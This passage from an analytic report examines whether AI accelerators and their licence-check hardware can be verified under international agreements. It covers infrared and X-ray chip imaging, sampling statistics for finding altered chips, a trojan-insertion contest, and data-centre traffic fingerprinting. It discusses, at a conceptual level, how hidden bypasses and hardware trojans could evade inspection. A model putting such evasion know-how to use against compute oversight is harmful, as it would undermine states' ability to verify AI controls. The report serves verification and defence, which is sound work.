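IRIS is better suited to a separate guarantee processor, the FlexHEG component that checks data going into and out of the accelerator. Huang expects the method to be used mainly on small security chips, which do not need the newest manufacturing processes. A 22 or 28 nanometre chip can run at around 1 GHz, and its designers could leave the back exposed and polished.

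This speed might be enough for some versions of FlexHEG. An H100's PCIe connection carries 128 gigabytes a second, so a processor at that clock speed would have to handle 128 bytes per cycle. Checking all traffic to memory would be much harder, because the processor would have to handle 3,000 bytes per cycle. The circuits that send and receive data at these rates might also need a newer manufacturing process.

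The accelerator beside the guarantee processor would still need some inspection, because an undeclared port could let data bypass the checks. Infrared pictures could help, because input-output circuits use large transistors and were among the clearest structures in Huang's pictures. An extra high-speed port should therefore be easier to find than a few extra gates.

FlexHEG's protective enclosure conflicts with infrared inspection. Flashbots notes that IRIS needs the back of the chip exposed, which rules out covering it with an opaque coating or a tamper-detecting mesh during inspection. The verifier would have to photograph every chip just before sealing it. Huang suggests the same order for personal devices, with glitter in the sealing epoxy. Once a chip is sealed, a second inspector could check the seal but not repeat the infrared inspection. For an agreement between states, inspectors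 from both sides would therefore probably have to be present for the imaging and sealing.

### Thousands of scattered blocks

Petrie's security blocks are harder to check because they must be on the accelerator itself. Each block in the illustrative chip would be about 18 pixels wide in the image. An inspector could see whether each declared position contains roughly the right density of logic, but not whether that logic is a real signature checker or a set of dummy gates. The inspector would still need the tests that withdraw one licence at a time, and a local electromagnetic probe to show that each block does its own checking.

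How much logic could be hidden depends on how accurately software can count gates. If counts were accurate to 1%, a block of 12,500 gates could contain 125 undetected extra gates, enough for a 64-bit trigger. A self-test could limit some kinds of cheating that use those gates, but not the dormant bypass.

Averaging pictures of 2,000 identical blocks might reveal smaller changes, because it would reduce random noise about 45-fold. One OR gate added at the same place in every block would affect about 4% of a pixel's area, which might then stand out. To recognise it as a change, the inspector would need to predict the genuine picture to within a few per cent. No published IRIS work has tested this, and Petrie's suggestion of using several different layouts would leave fewer matching copies to average.

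Neither the pictures nor the averaging would show the higher metal layers, so IRIS cannot trace the wire from the licence circuit to the arithmetic units. Huang proposes future work that would heat a chosen spot with a laser and measure the change in the chip's current, which can depend on the data stored there. This might help confirm what a particular circuit is doing, but it would not replace a map of the wiring.

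### X-ray ptychography

X-rays can show the wiring as well as the transistors. In ptychography, a narrow X-ray beam scans the sample in overlapping spots, and a detector records how each spot scatters the beam. The overlap lets a computer work out an image that fits all the recordings. Repeating this from many angles produces a three-dimensional picture.

In 2017, researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute used ptychographic X-ray tomography to image part of a 22 nanometre Intel processor (Levi and Aeppli, *The Naked Chip*, 2022). The image had a resolution of 14.6 nanometres, and the narrowest wires were about 45 nanometres wide (*Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions with high resolution*). The imaging itself did no damage, but the team first had to cut a pillar 11 micrometres across from the chip (Physics World, *Researchers see inside integrated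 circuits at high resolution*).

A variant called laminography tilts the sample so that a flat piece of chip can rotate in the beam, which avoids cutting out a pillar. In 2019 it reached a resolution of 18.9 nanometres on a chip made with a 16 nanometre process. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) showed that such images can recover the correct connections between metal layers. Infrared images lack this information, which is relevant to the "connected" claim.

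The resolution record has since improved to 4 nanometres, on a commercial chip from a 7 nanometre process. The researchers took several short exposures at each position instead of one long one, which let them correct for a slight wobble in the beam. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours and that an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory cut this to one hour. The upgrade is now finished, and *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) describes new optics for the instrument.

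Speed remains the main obstacle. The 4 nanometre method recorded about 14,000 resolution elements (the smallest distinguishable volumes) a second. *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography* (Batey, Rau and Cipiccia, 2022) describes a scan at Britain's Diamond Light Source that covered a cube 20 micrometres wide in under three hours, at a coarser resolution. One security block in the illustrative accelerator is also 20 micrometres wide, so the results can be scaled up. The table assumes circuitry 5 micrometres deep for the 4 nanometre scans, and its last column assumes the full 40-fold improvement.

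| Part scanned | Diamond's 2022 speed | 4 nm, 2024 speed | 4 nm, 40 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One security block | 3 hours | 26 days | 15 hours |
| Ten blocks | 30 hours | 260 days | 6 days |
| All 2,000 blocks | 250 days | 140 years | 3.5 years |
| Whole chip | 680 years | 140,000 years | 3,500 years |

Scanning a few blocks and their connections might therefore be practical, but searching the whole accelerator for a bypass is not. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that the method is too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They plan to use the layered structure of chips to collect data faster and reduce radiation damage. That damage also matters if the inspected chip will go back into service.

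High-resolution ptychography normally needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. Few exist, so most chips would have to be shipped to one, and someone could swap or alter a chip on the way. Inspectors could accompany a small sample, but not every AI chip in a data centre.

Smaller X-ray instruments are further behind. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (Levine, Alpert and colleagues, 2023) describes imaging a region of a 130-nanometre chip without cutting it out. The method requires a layer of platinum on the chip to generate the X-rays. According to *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (2022), the chip stops working during preparation for this kind of scan.

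## Whether finished AI chips can be verified: the Oxford objection and the replies

The imaging methods described so far either destroy a chip or show too little detail to check its logic. Because of this limit, Harack and colleagues argue in their 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that checking the most advanced chips after manufacture does not appear feasible, and that rival states may have to build such chips together to trust them.

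### The argument

The objection has three stated premises:

1. No known method can image tens of billions of transistors, spread across dozens of layers, without destroying the chip.
2. A state cannot use a chip that it has destroyed.
3. No known method can prove that two chips are identical. A state that examined dozens of chips could therefore still have a backdoor in the others.

Harack and colleagues conclude that even a state with extensive resources probably could not prove that a particular working chip complies. They limit this conclusion to chips above some level of complexity, which they do not specify, and suggest that others investigate where it lies.

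The argument also needs a fourth premise, that the verifier must be sure about every chip. A footnote in the report relaxes this premise by noting that random inspection might constrain a cheat who has to modify a lot of hardware, though it cannot protect against one who needs only a single modified device. Much of the disagreement about finished chips depends on which of these cases applies.

Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years, using purpose-built verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. So their objection is mainly a reason not to make an agreement depend on a feature inside the accelerator.

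### How well the premises hold

The first premise holds for a whole accelerator. X-ray ptychography can resolve the wiring, but imaging the entire chip would take many thousands of years. Infrared imaging takes hours but cannot resolve the gates. Harack and colleagues also doubt that anyone could image every layer of a leading chip destructively. The published evidence doesn't settle this, because the Bochum comparison of chips with their layout files included no chips below 28 nanometres.

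The premise is weaker for unfinished chips. Each layer is exposed until the factory covers it, and chipmakers already use electron beams to look for defects at this stage. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors could examine a sample of chips midway through production. They could then photograph the transistors without removing any metal, although the factory could still change the later layers.

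Inspectors inside the factory would also see valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues expect chip designers, foundries and their governments to strongly resist this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* replies that the loss may be smaller than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design of leading AI chips.

The second premise is true, but destroying chips need not be very costly. If the verifier destroyed 300 of a million accelerators, the prover would lose 0.03% of its chips, worth $9 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each. *Design for Assurance* (2023) notes that nobody can destroy a whole batch to find a few altered chips, but adds that details learned from destroying some could make side-channel tests of the rest more accurate.

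The third premise is also true if "prove" means "show with certainty". A power or electromagnetic fingerprint links the sampled chips to the others only statistically, and it would probably miss a small bypass. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* calls the result a "practical assurance discontinuity". Laboratories can examine a few parts thoroughly, while the rest get quick checks that a well-made trojan can pass.

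However, chips from one factory share masks, and Ansari regards a backdoor that spreads through an entire production run as the more serious threat from states. A verifier could find such a change by examining one chip, if the examination was good enough. To alter only a few chips, a cheat would need a second set of masks for at least one layer or have to edit finished chips one at a time.

This lets the verifier choose samples more efficiently. About 64 accelerators of 800 square millimetres fit on a standard wafer. If the factory processes wafers in lots of 25, each lot contains about 1,600 chips, and a million chips come from about 625 lots. Suppose the cheat uses altered masks for one whole lot. Picking 625 chips at random from the million would give the verifier a 63% chance of including an altered one, while taking one chip from every lot would guarantee it. The cheat could respond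 by altering only one wafer in the lot, which would reduce the verifier's chance to one in 25.

### The sampling arithmetic

Suppose that someone has altered a fraction f of all the chips, and that the verifier picks n chips at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of being genuine, so the probability that the sample misses every altered chip is

P(miss) = (1 − f)^n

If f is 1% and n is 300, P(miss) is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. The table gives other cases for a supply of one million chips.

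| Altered chips | Fraction f | Chance that 300 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 26% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 300,000 |

A 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip requires about 3/f samples, where f is the fraction of chips that are altered. This rule of thumb assumes an unlimited supply, which makes little difference unless the sample is a large share of the chips. If ten chips in a supply of one million are altered, the rule gives 300,000 samples, but the verifier would need about 259,000, which is still more than a quarter of the supply.

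Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices. They calculate that a cheat who tried to slip 1,000 altered devices past this check would have a 63% chance of being caught:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.63

The footnote wrongly describes this formula as the chance that the sample contains no altered devices, but the 63% figure is correct. With 100 altered devices, the chance of sampling at least one falls to about 10%, and with 10,000 it rises above 99.99%.

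Aarne and Petrie also suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. This would make a dormant bypass harder to find, because the cheaper tests would probably miss it. If the inspectors imaged one sampled device in ten, the chance of imaging at least one of the 1,000 altered devices would fall from 63% to about 10%.

A cheat could also build up a stock of altered chips slowly. Suppose the factory makes a million chips a year and alters 2,000 of them each year for five years. A verifier who samples 300 chips a year has a 45% chance of catching the cheat in any one year and a 95% chance over all five. Spreading the same 10,000 altered chips over more production doesn't help the cheat if the verifier keeps sampling the same fraction of chips.

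### One altered chip or thousands

How small a fraction the verifier must be able to detect depends on what the cheat wants to do. Aarne and Petrie distinguish several goals:

- **Training a large model against the rules** requires a large number of altered devices.
- **Running or fine-tuning a model against the rules** is possible with a few devices, though doing it on a large scale takes more.
- **Stealing a powerful model** from a protected system may take only one.

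Random inspection fails only in the last case. Harack and colleagues give the example of a group of AI chips that trust one another and exchange unencrypted data, where a single altered chip could give an outsider access to a lot of sensitive information. If one chip in a million were altered, a sample of 300 would have a 0.03% chance of including it.

Rules on large training runs are much easier to protect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that the verifier confirm only that "not many" advanced AI chips at reported locations lack the required features. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly focuses on work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months.

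For example, suppose a forbidden training run needs 10,000 chips that ignore the licence check. If the prover has a million chips, it must alter 1% of them, and about 300 samples would be enough. Harack and colleagues expect the world's stock of data-centre AI chips to reach the tens of millions. If the prover owned ten million, the same 10,000 altered chips would be 0.1% of its stock, and the verifier would need about 3,000 samples. The required sample would remain about 0.03% of the prover's stock.

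A cheat could need fewer altered chips, though, if it used them for longer or if better training methods reduced the computation needed. The parties would have to decide how large a violation they want to catch, and increase the sample if smaller violations became dangerous.

Random inspection therefore works reasonably well for a licence check meant to limit large training runs, but poorly for a security feature meant to protect a secret model. An agreement that relied on the same chip for both purposes would need further protection for the model.

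### When the examination misses the change

The formula assumes that the verifier recognises every altered chip in the sample. If the examination recognises only a fraction d of them, and its misses are random, the formula becomes

P(miss) = (1 − f × d)^n

The Bochum study's 2023 result for replaced cells at 28 nanometres gives a d of 0.5. With that d and an f of 1%, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%, and the verifier would need a sample of about 600 to reach 95%.

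Misses may not be random, since look-alike cells would hide the same substitution in every chip. Similarly, if inspectors examine only part of the chip and the bypass is elsewhere, d is zero and no number of samples will reveal it.

The amount of work depends heavily on this choice. In the illustrative accelerator, photographing the cell layer and a dozen metal layers of ten security blocks would take about 41 hours of microscope time. Doing this for 300 chips would take about 12,000 hours, or roughly seven weeks with ten microscopes, not counting preparation. At the error rate of the improved 2026 method, the cell layers alone would produce about 2,700 false alarms for people to review. Photographing the entire cell layer of all 300 chips would take one microscope 21,000 years.

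*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests speeding up the work by imaging several chips at once, grinding separate copies down to different layers, and using many electron beams on each layer. It notes that some machines for making chip masks have 260,000 beams. An imaging tool with that many beams, each as fast as the microscope in the Bochum study, could image a layer of the illustrative accelerator in about two and a half hours. The mask machines draw patterns and do not take pictures, so such a tool might be possible with a lot of investment but is not available now.

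The same paper also suggests scanning only certain components, such as a known security module. That would be much quicker, but the paper warns that a root of trust (the circuit that holds a chip's keys and authenticates its software) could be a decoy. The verifier would have to confirm that it works with the rest of the chip.

Even if a chip matched its layout file perfectly, the verifier would still have to check the design. Scher and Thiergart therefore combine tests of manufactured chips with a mutual review of chip designs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two ways to link the layout to the design. The verifier could reconstruct the circuit from the layout, or rerun the design software and compare its output with the layout. Rerunning the software can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a modern design, and may not reproduce the layout exactly.

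### Proving what a destroyed chip contained

If a laboratory finds that a chip has been altered, the prover could deny it. Once the laboratory has ground the chip away, the main evidence is its own pictures, which the prover could accuse it of faking. A dishonest or careless laboratory could also report that a chip was clean without examining it properly.

*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes published on Flashbots' forum, considers how people who do not trust one another could deal with this. The participants did not arrive at a complete protocol, but they outlined one:

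1. The manufacturer registers every chip in a batch on a public ledger. It may include some chips that it has deliberately altered, and it locks in a secret list of them.
2. A public source of random numbers selects the chips for examination. Whistleblowers can also nominate chips if they put down a deposit.
3. The laboratories publish their results, and the manufacturer then reveals the list of deliberately altered chips.
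4. The random numbers assign the remaining chips to the buyers.

The manufacturer has to register the chips before anyone knows which ones the laboratories will examine. Otherwise, it could keep altered chips out of the sample.

The planted chips test the laboratories. If a laboratory found all 20 planted alterations, that would show with 95% confidence that it can find at least 86% of alterations of that kind, though it might still miss other kinds. The participants also worried that asking a manufacturer to make altered chips would create new opportunities for attack. An independent party could instead alter the layout file given to the laboratory, as in the Bochum study.

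The workshop participants left two cases unresolved. If a laboratory fails to flag a chip on the secret list, either the laboratory was careless or the manufacturer lied about the chip. If it flags a chip that is not on the list, either the chip contains a real trojan or the laboratory made a false accusation. The participants suggested carrying out the examination in public, as in some vote recounts. They also considered stopping partway and keeping the rest of the chip as evidence.

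For an agreement between states, experts from both sides could attend the whole examination and take away identical copies of each image as the microscope records it. They could also set aside other chips from the same wafer. If the alteration came from the masks, those chips should contain it too, and a laboratory chosen by the prover could repeat the examination. The evidence would be much weaker if the cheater had edited only one chip, because no other chip would contain the alteration.

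### Tying the tested chip to its identity

The verifier also has to show that the chip in the laboratory is the one it selected, because the prover might otherwise deliver a genuine chip in place of an altered one. A printed serial number is easy to copy, so a secret key inside the chip is better evidence. Harack and colleagues point out that Nvidia's H100 has such a key. The chip signs a random number from the inspector, who checks the signature against the public key in the register.

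This has two weaknesses. The chip can't sign anything once the laboratory has taken it apart, so the signature doesn't show whose remains are under the microscope. The prover might also place a genuine chip in front of the inspector and secretly pass the random number to the altered chip elsewhere, which would return the correct signature. An inspector could deal with both weaknesses by following a strict procedure:

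1. Collect the selected chip directly from its server or from the production line.
2. Put it on the inspector's own test board in a shielded room, so that it cannot communicate with another chip, and ask it for a signature.
3. Photograph the package and any unique marks, then seal the chip in a container that both sides have signed.
4. Open the container in the laboratory with both sides present, and keep a continuous video record until the examination ends.

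Even then, the signature would prove only that the chip holds a particular key. A manufacturer that copied the key before delivery could have put it in two chips. The workshop participants suggested a hardware watermark that would remain readable on a partly destroyed chip, but they had not worked out how it would work. A watermark in the masks could identify the manufacturer or the design but not the individual chip, since every chip made from those masks would carry it.

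### A contest to keep trojans out of 7 nanometre layouts

If inspectors cannot examine every finished chip, designers could try to pack the layout so tightly that a foundry has no room to add anything. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest that tested this idea on layouts for a 7 nanometre process, which are much closer to an AI accelerator than the chips in the Bochum study.

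Four blue teams with 23 designers in total spent about 3,240 hours strengthening the layouts of several circuits. A red team of three spent about 1,080 hours trying to insert trojans into them. The attackers had the complete layout files and the timing limits of each circuit, as attackers at a foundry realistically would. They also knew which registers held sensitive data.

The rules required a defended layout to meet every timing and manufacturing requirement. Neither side could use filler cells or spare cells (unused logic that designers include for late changes), because an attacker can remove these without disturbing the circuit. The blue teams therefore had to protect the circuit by rearranging its working cells and wires. Even highly optimised layouts kept some weaknesses that the red team could exploit.

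This is good evidence that a careful layout does not remove the need for inspection. It is weaker evidence for the Oxford objection, because the contest involved inserting trojans into layout files, not finding them in finished chips. Knechtel and colleagues say that ordinary testing might have exposed some of the trojans, since the red team did not have to make them hard to detect. But they note that inspecting finished chips gets harder with each new manufacturing process.

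The contest assumed an honest designer and a dishonest foundry. If the prover controls both the design and the fabrication, it can leave enough space for a bypass or include the bypass from the start. The verifier would then have to require a tight layout as well as review it.

### Watching the chips being made

Harack and colleagues accept that states could trust advanced chips if they found a way to oversee production without revealing its secrets. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) develop this approach in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*. Since no single countermeasure is enough, they recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. Neutral organisations could carry out the checks, and privacy-preserving data sharing could reduce the exposure of trade secrets.

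Aarne and Petrie list more concrete safeguards for FlexHEG's guarantee processor. The production machines could be locked to the approved design, so making anything else would need permission from an international body. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip. Representatives of each bloc would be on site at all times, and the chips would travel between factories in tamper-evident packaging.

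They would also assign chips at random, first to testing facilities and then to customers, which would make a small number of altered chips less useful. Suppose a cheat slips 1,000 altered chips into a million and then buys 10,000 chips for its own data centre. It can expect to receive only ten of the altered ones. This would be a strong defence against a factory that secretly works with one customer, but a state that made all its own chips would have to agree to exchange some of them with other states.

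Several layers of checks can catch more cheating than one good test. If three independent checks each missed 30% of attempts, only 2.7% of attempts would get past all three. In practice, the checks might share a weakness. A bypass in the approved design would pass the factory's controls, the independent tests and the comparison with the layout file, because none of them tests the design itself. Aarne and Petrie's proposal therefore depends on a detailed international review of the design before production starts.

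Layered oversight is a plausible answer for future chips, but it does little for the accelerators already in data centres, because no foreign inspectors watched their production.

### Trusting a simpler chip

Another reply is to accept that the accelerator is too complicated to verify and to rely on a simpler chip beside it, the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing this processor's complete design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. Harack and colleagues regard FlexHEG as a possible way around their objection.

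The guarantee processor could be made with an older manufacturing process, such as the 28 nanometre one in the Bochum study. A small chip would also take much less time to photograph. Harack and colleagues warn that easily inspected chips are likely to be slower, which matters most if the processor has to check memory traffic.

Petrie and Aarne also consider using an FPGA, whose regular structure might make irregularities easier to see. The user can also load one of many equivalent configurations, and a foundry that doesn't know where a circuit will sit would find it hard to build a trojan that attacks it.

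Scanning random processors still leaves a small chance that an altered one escapes detection. Where a single altered chip could do serious damage, redundancy would help more. Each device could contain two guarantee processors, one made by each rival bloc, and lock itself if their outputs differed. A hidden bypass in one processor would then be useless unless the other had a matching one. Unlike sampling, this would protect even devices that nobody examines.

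Aarne and Petrie imagine that adding a second processor for redundancy might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip. Both sides would still need to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. Petrie and Aarne add that someone might sabotage the device by compromising one processor so that its outputs don't match the other's. With three processors, a majority vote could overrule the compromised one.

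### Systems that need no mutually trusted chip

Some recent proposals avoid asking both sides to trust any particular processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre in a form that the operator cannot change later. It relies on hashes, short numbers calculated from a piece of data in such a way that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same result. The system would work roughly as follows:

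1. Engineers attach a network tap, a device that reads passing traffic, to every data-carrying wire between the AI cluster and the outside world.
2. The taps calculate hashes of the traffic, which reveal almost nothing about its content.
3. An auditor later picks some of the hashes and demands the original data.
4. The operator sends the data to a secure verification facility, which can check that it matches the hashes and examine it without revealing it to the auditor.

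An operator who had run a forbidden computation would have to supply either the incriminating data or false data that did not match the hashes. The tap performs a much simpler task than an accelerator. In principle, each side could calculate the hashes on its own equipment and compare the results, so neither would have to trust the other's chips.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a related system that engineers could add to existing data centres. The paper is a working draft in which Cankaya invites specialists to point out mistakes. The system's main attraction is that it could cover accelerators that are already in use and have no governance feature.

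It also means the verifier would not have to rule out hidden circuits in the accelerators, as long as the accelerators' work produces traffic that the taps record and the auditor can check. The verifier would not learn whether a licence check is present, connected or unaltered, but might not need to know.

With taps, the main weakness moves from the chip to the building. The taps are useful only if they cover every connection, and Harack and colleagues point out that small transmitters are easy to hide. To rule out a secret link, inspectors would have to search a data centre full of unverified hardware, then make sure nobody brought in anything new. This also requires proving a negative, which could be difficult, but inspectors can at least search a building without destroying it.

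The system would also detect violations only after they happened. Its hashes and audits would give other states evidence to act on, whereas an off-switch is meant to stop an unlicensed computation immediately. If the parties want the hardware itself to prevent violations, they will still have to confirm that some chip contains a working control.
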